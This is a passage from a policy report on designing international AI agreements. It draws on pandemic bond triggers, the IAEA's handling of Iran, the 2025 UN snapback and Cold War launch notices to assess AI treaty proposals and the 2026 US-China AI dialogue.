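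COVID-19 met the conditions, but late. By the end of February 2020, it had caused enough deaths in enough countries, but the contract also required that twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began and that cases were growing at a set rate in the countries the bonds covered. In early April, the checking firm found that the growth condition hadn't yet been met. In mid-April, it found that the condition had been met as of March 31. The bonds and related contracts then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or about $3 million each. By then the disease had killed well over 100,000 people.

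The delay arose because the conditions had to be acceptable to the investors who would lose money when they were met, and those investors wanted payouts to be rare and easy to verify. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail. States negotiating an AI agreement would be in much the same position as the investors. A government that expects its own companies to cross a threshold will want the threshold set high, with several conditions and a waiting period. Because an automatic trigger would remove the government's discretion once the agreement is in force, it gives the government more reason to weaken the trigger during negotiations.

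### From the first findings on Iran to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its statute seems to make escalation to the Security Council automatic only once the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 states, has found non-compliance. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board "shall report" to the Security Council any non-compliance it "finds to have occurred", but the statute sets no deadline for that finding.

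In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and the process then went as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | The Director General reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities |
| November 2003 | The Board "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches but makes no formal finding of non-compliance |
| September 2005 | The Board finds non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and postpones the referral |
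| February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council |
| December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions |

The referral came 32 months after the Director General's first report, and sanctions came ten months after that. Disagreement over how to respond delayed the referral more than a lack of evidence did. The Board already had evidence of serious breaches in 2003, and the United States wanted a referral that year, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate, and the Board preferred to act by consensus.

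There is a good argument that they were right. While Iran faced the threat of referral, it suspended much of its enrichment work and let inspectors see more than its basic agreement required. It withdrew that extra access as soon as the Board referred it, and restarted enrichment. An automatic referral in 2003 might have brought both steps forward by more than two years. But Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had kept installing equipment at another site, Isfahan, during its talks with the Europeans.

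The Board also treated similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, in one case almost to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but never formally found non-compliance. Leniency was reasonable because the quantities were tiny and South Korea had cooperated. But South Korea was also an American ally, and Iran could point to the contrast. A rival will make the same complaint whenever a body of states excuses one country over its AI model and escalates against another.

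### The snapback of 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the UN would lift its sanctions on Iran. The negotiators faced the problem that if Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China could veto a Security Council resolution to restore them.

Their solution, in Security Council Resolution 2231, was the *snapback*. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continued* the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. This is reverse voting in which a veto helps to restore sanctions. Russia could no longer stop the sanctions by blocking a resolution, while Britain or France could start the process and veto any attempt to stop it.

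Britain, France and Germany used this power on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before it expired. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran reopened its sites to inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides didn't reach a deal. On September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of September 27.

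The process took 30 days, compared with 42 months between the first report on Iran and the first sanctions. It was faster partly because the sanctions already existed, so nobody had to negotiate them.

The EU restored its own sanctions within days, but Russia and China, two of the states whose cooperation mattered most, did not accept that the trigger had worked. They argued that the three European states' notification had no legal effect because those states had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. Even if they were wrong, nobody could force them to apply the sanctions.

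An automatic process still needs somebody to accept that it has begun, and an earlier attempt to use the snapback failed because of a dispute over who could start it. The United States had left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, claiming that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

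An AI treaty could borrow the idea by making permission expire. For example, it could allow models above a certain threshold only under six-month permits that every major power must agree to renew. A veto would then stop a model instead of protecting it, but a rival could also veto a safe model. If China refused to renew a dangerous American model every time and a safe one 80% of the time, safeguards would cut the developer's chance of a halt by only 20 percentage points, too little to make them worth adopting in the earlier game. The snapback avoided this problem because the Europeans gained nothing commercially from hurting Iran, whereas the United States and China each want their own AI companies to win.

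### Who decides in the AI proposals

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed recent treaty proposals in 2025 and put forward their own *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Training above a compute threshold would automatically trigger mandatory audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could, at its discretion, pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

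These institutes have the right expertise, but they belong to governments. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Deciding by consensus would give every developer's home state a veto, while deciding by majority would require the United States to accept that foreign officials could stop an American company. The network described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) didn't include China, so at first it could pause only its members' developers.

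The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that leaves much less to judgment. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². In this report's terms, the ban threshold is a red line and the monitoring threshold is a warning threshold. Nobody would have to find that a particular model was dangerous. The ban would stop frontier training immediately, since its threshold is a tenth of the EU's.

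Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them, which is easier to agree on than the meaning of a test score. Somebody would still have to lower the limits as training methods improved, and MIRI concedes that such advances could weaken the agreement. The hardest decision is how to respond when a state breaks the ban. The draft would let other parties take protective action, with force as a last resort. Each powerful state could therefore decide for itself whether to act, even if it had misread the evidence. MIRI also accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

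Several proposals are modeled on the IAEA. In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an international authority that could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. This would give the agency the power to escalate. The IAEA can't order a reactor to close, and its Board took almost three years to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

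Belfield's version gives the agency less power over models and more influence over states. National regulators would assess training runs, halt those that broke the rules and, in time, decide which models companies could release. An international agency would set common standards and certify each country's system. The agency would grow out of the existing institutes, which would begin with joint evaluations and later try out data centre inspections. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips.

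Belfield relies on how few companies make those chips. Each of the nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This concentration solves part of the enforcement problem, because exporters can withhold chips without the offender's consent. Withholding chips also takes effect gradually, as the offender's existing chips become obsolete, so it is less drastic than switching off a model.

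But the states that control the supply would be unlikely to cut themselves off. They also already use chips against each other. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China would have trouble believing that an agency's decision to withhold chips was about safety. Someone would also have to decide to withdraw a certificate, and if that were a board of states like the IAEA's, its members could delay the decision just as the IAEA's did.

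| Proposal | Automatic part | Who decides on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold | The network of national institutes |
| MIRI's draft | Monitoring above 10²² operations, a ban above 10²⁴ | The treaty itself, but the parties enforce it |
| OpenAI's leaders in 2023 | Inspection above a threshold | The international authority |
| Belfield's agency | No chip imports without a certificate | National regulators for models, the agency for certificates |

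Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and his plan depends on AI progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing power. If small models catch up, both his chip controls and MIRI's limits become much less effective.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for any of these proposals, have agreed on much less. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November.

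The two announcements use different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to the term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers only to "AI-related incidents". The Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, so the difference may only reflect a preference in wording. In a treaty, though, one side could argue that it had no duty to report an accident with an ordinary chatbot because the accident wasn't a super-intelligence incident.

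Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. The announced terms contain no warning threshold and no body that could make a finding, so each government decides for itself whether an incident is one the other should know about.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter later, because an agreement can't use a test score to trigger stricter obligations until both sides accept the test. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because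 he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). At the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

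Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which also left each side free to stay silent. The superpowers later added duties that left less room for choice. Under a 1988 agreement, each must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said it would keep giving these notices even after it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023.

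A missile launch is easy to define, and the other side's satellites would see it, so hiding one gains little. Few AI events are as easy to define and detect. The closest might be the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an AI agent from one country breaking into a network in the other. The two governments could list such events and set a deadline for reporting them without giving anyone the power to halt a model.
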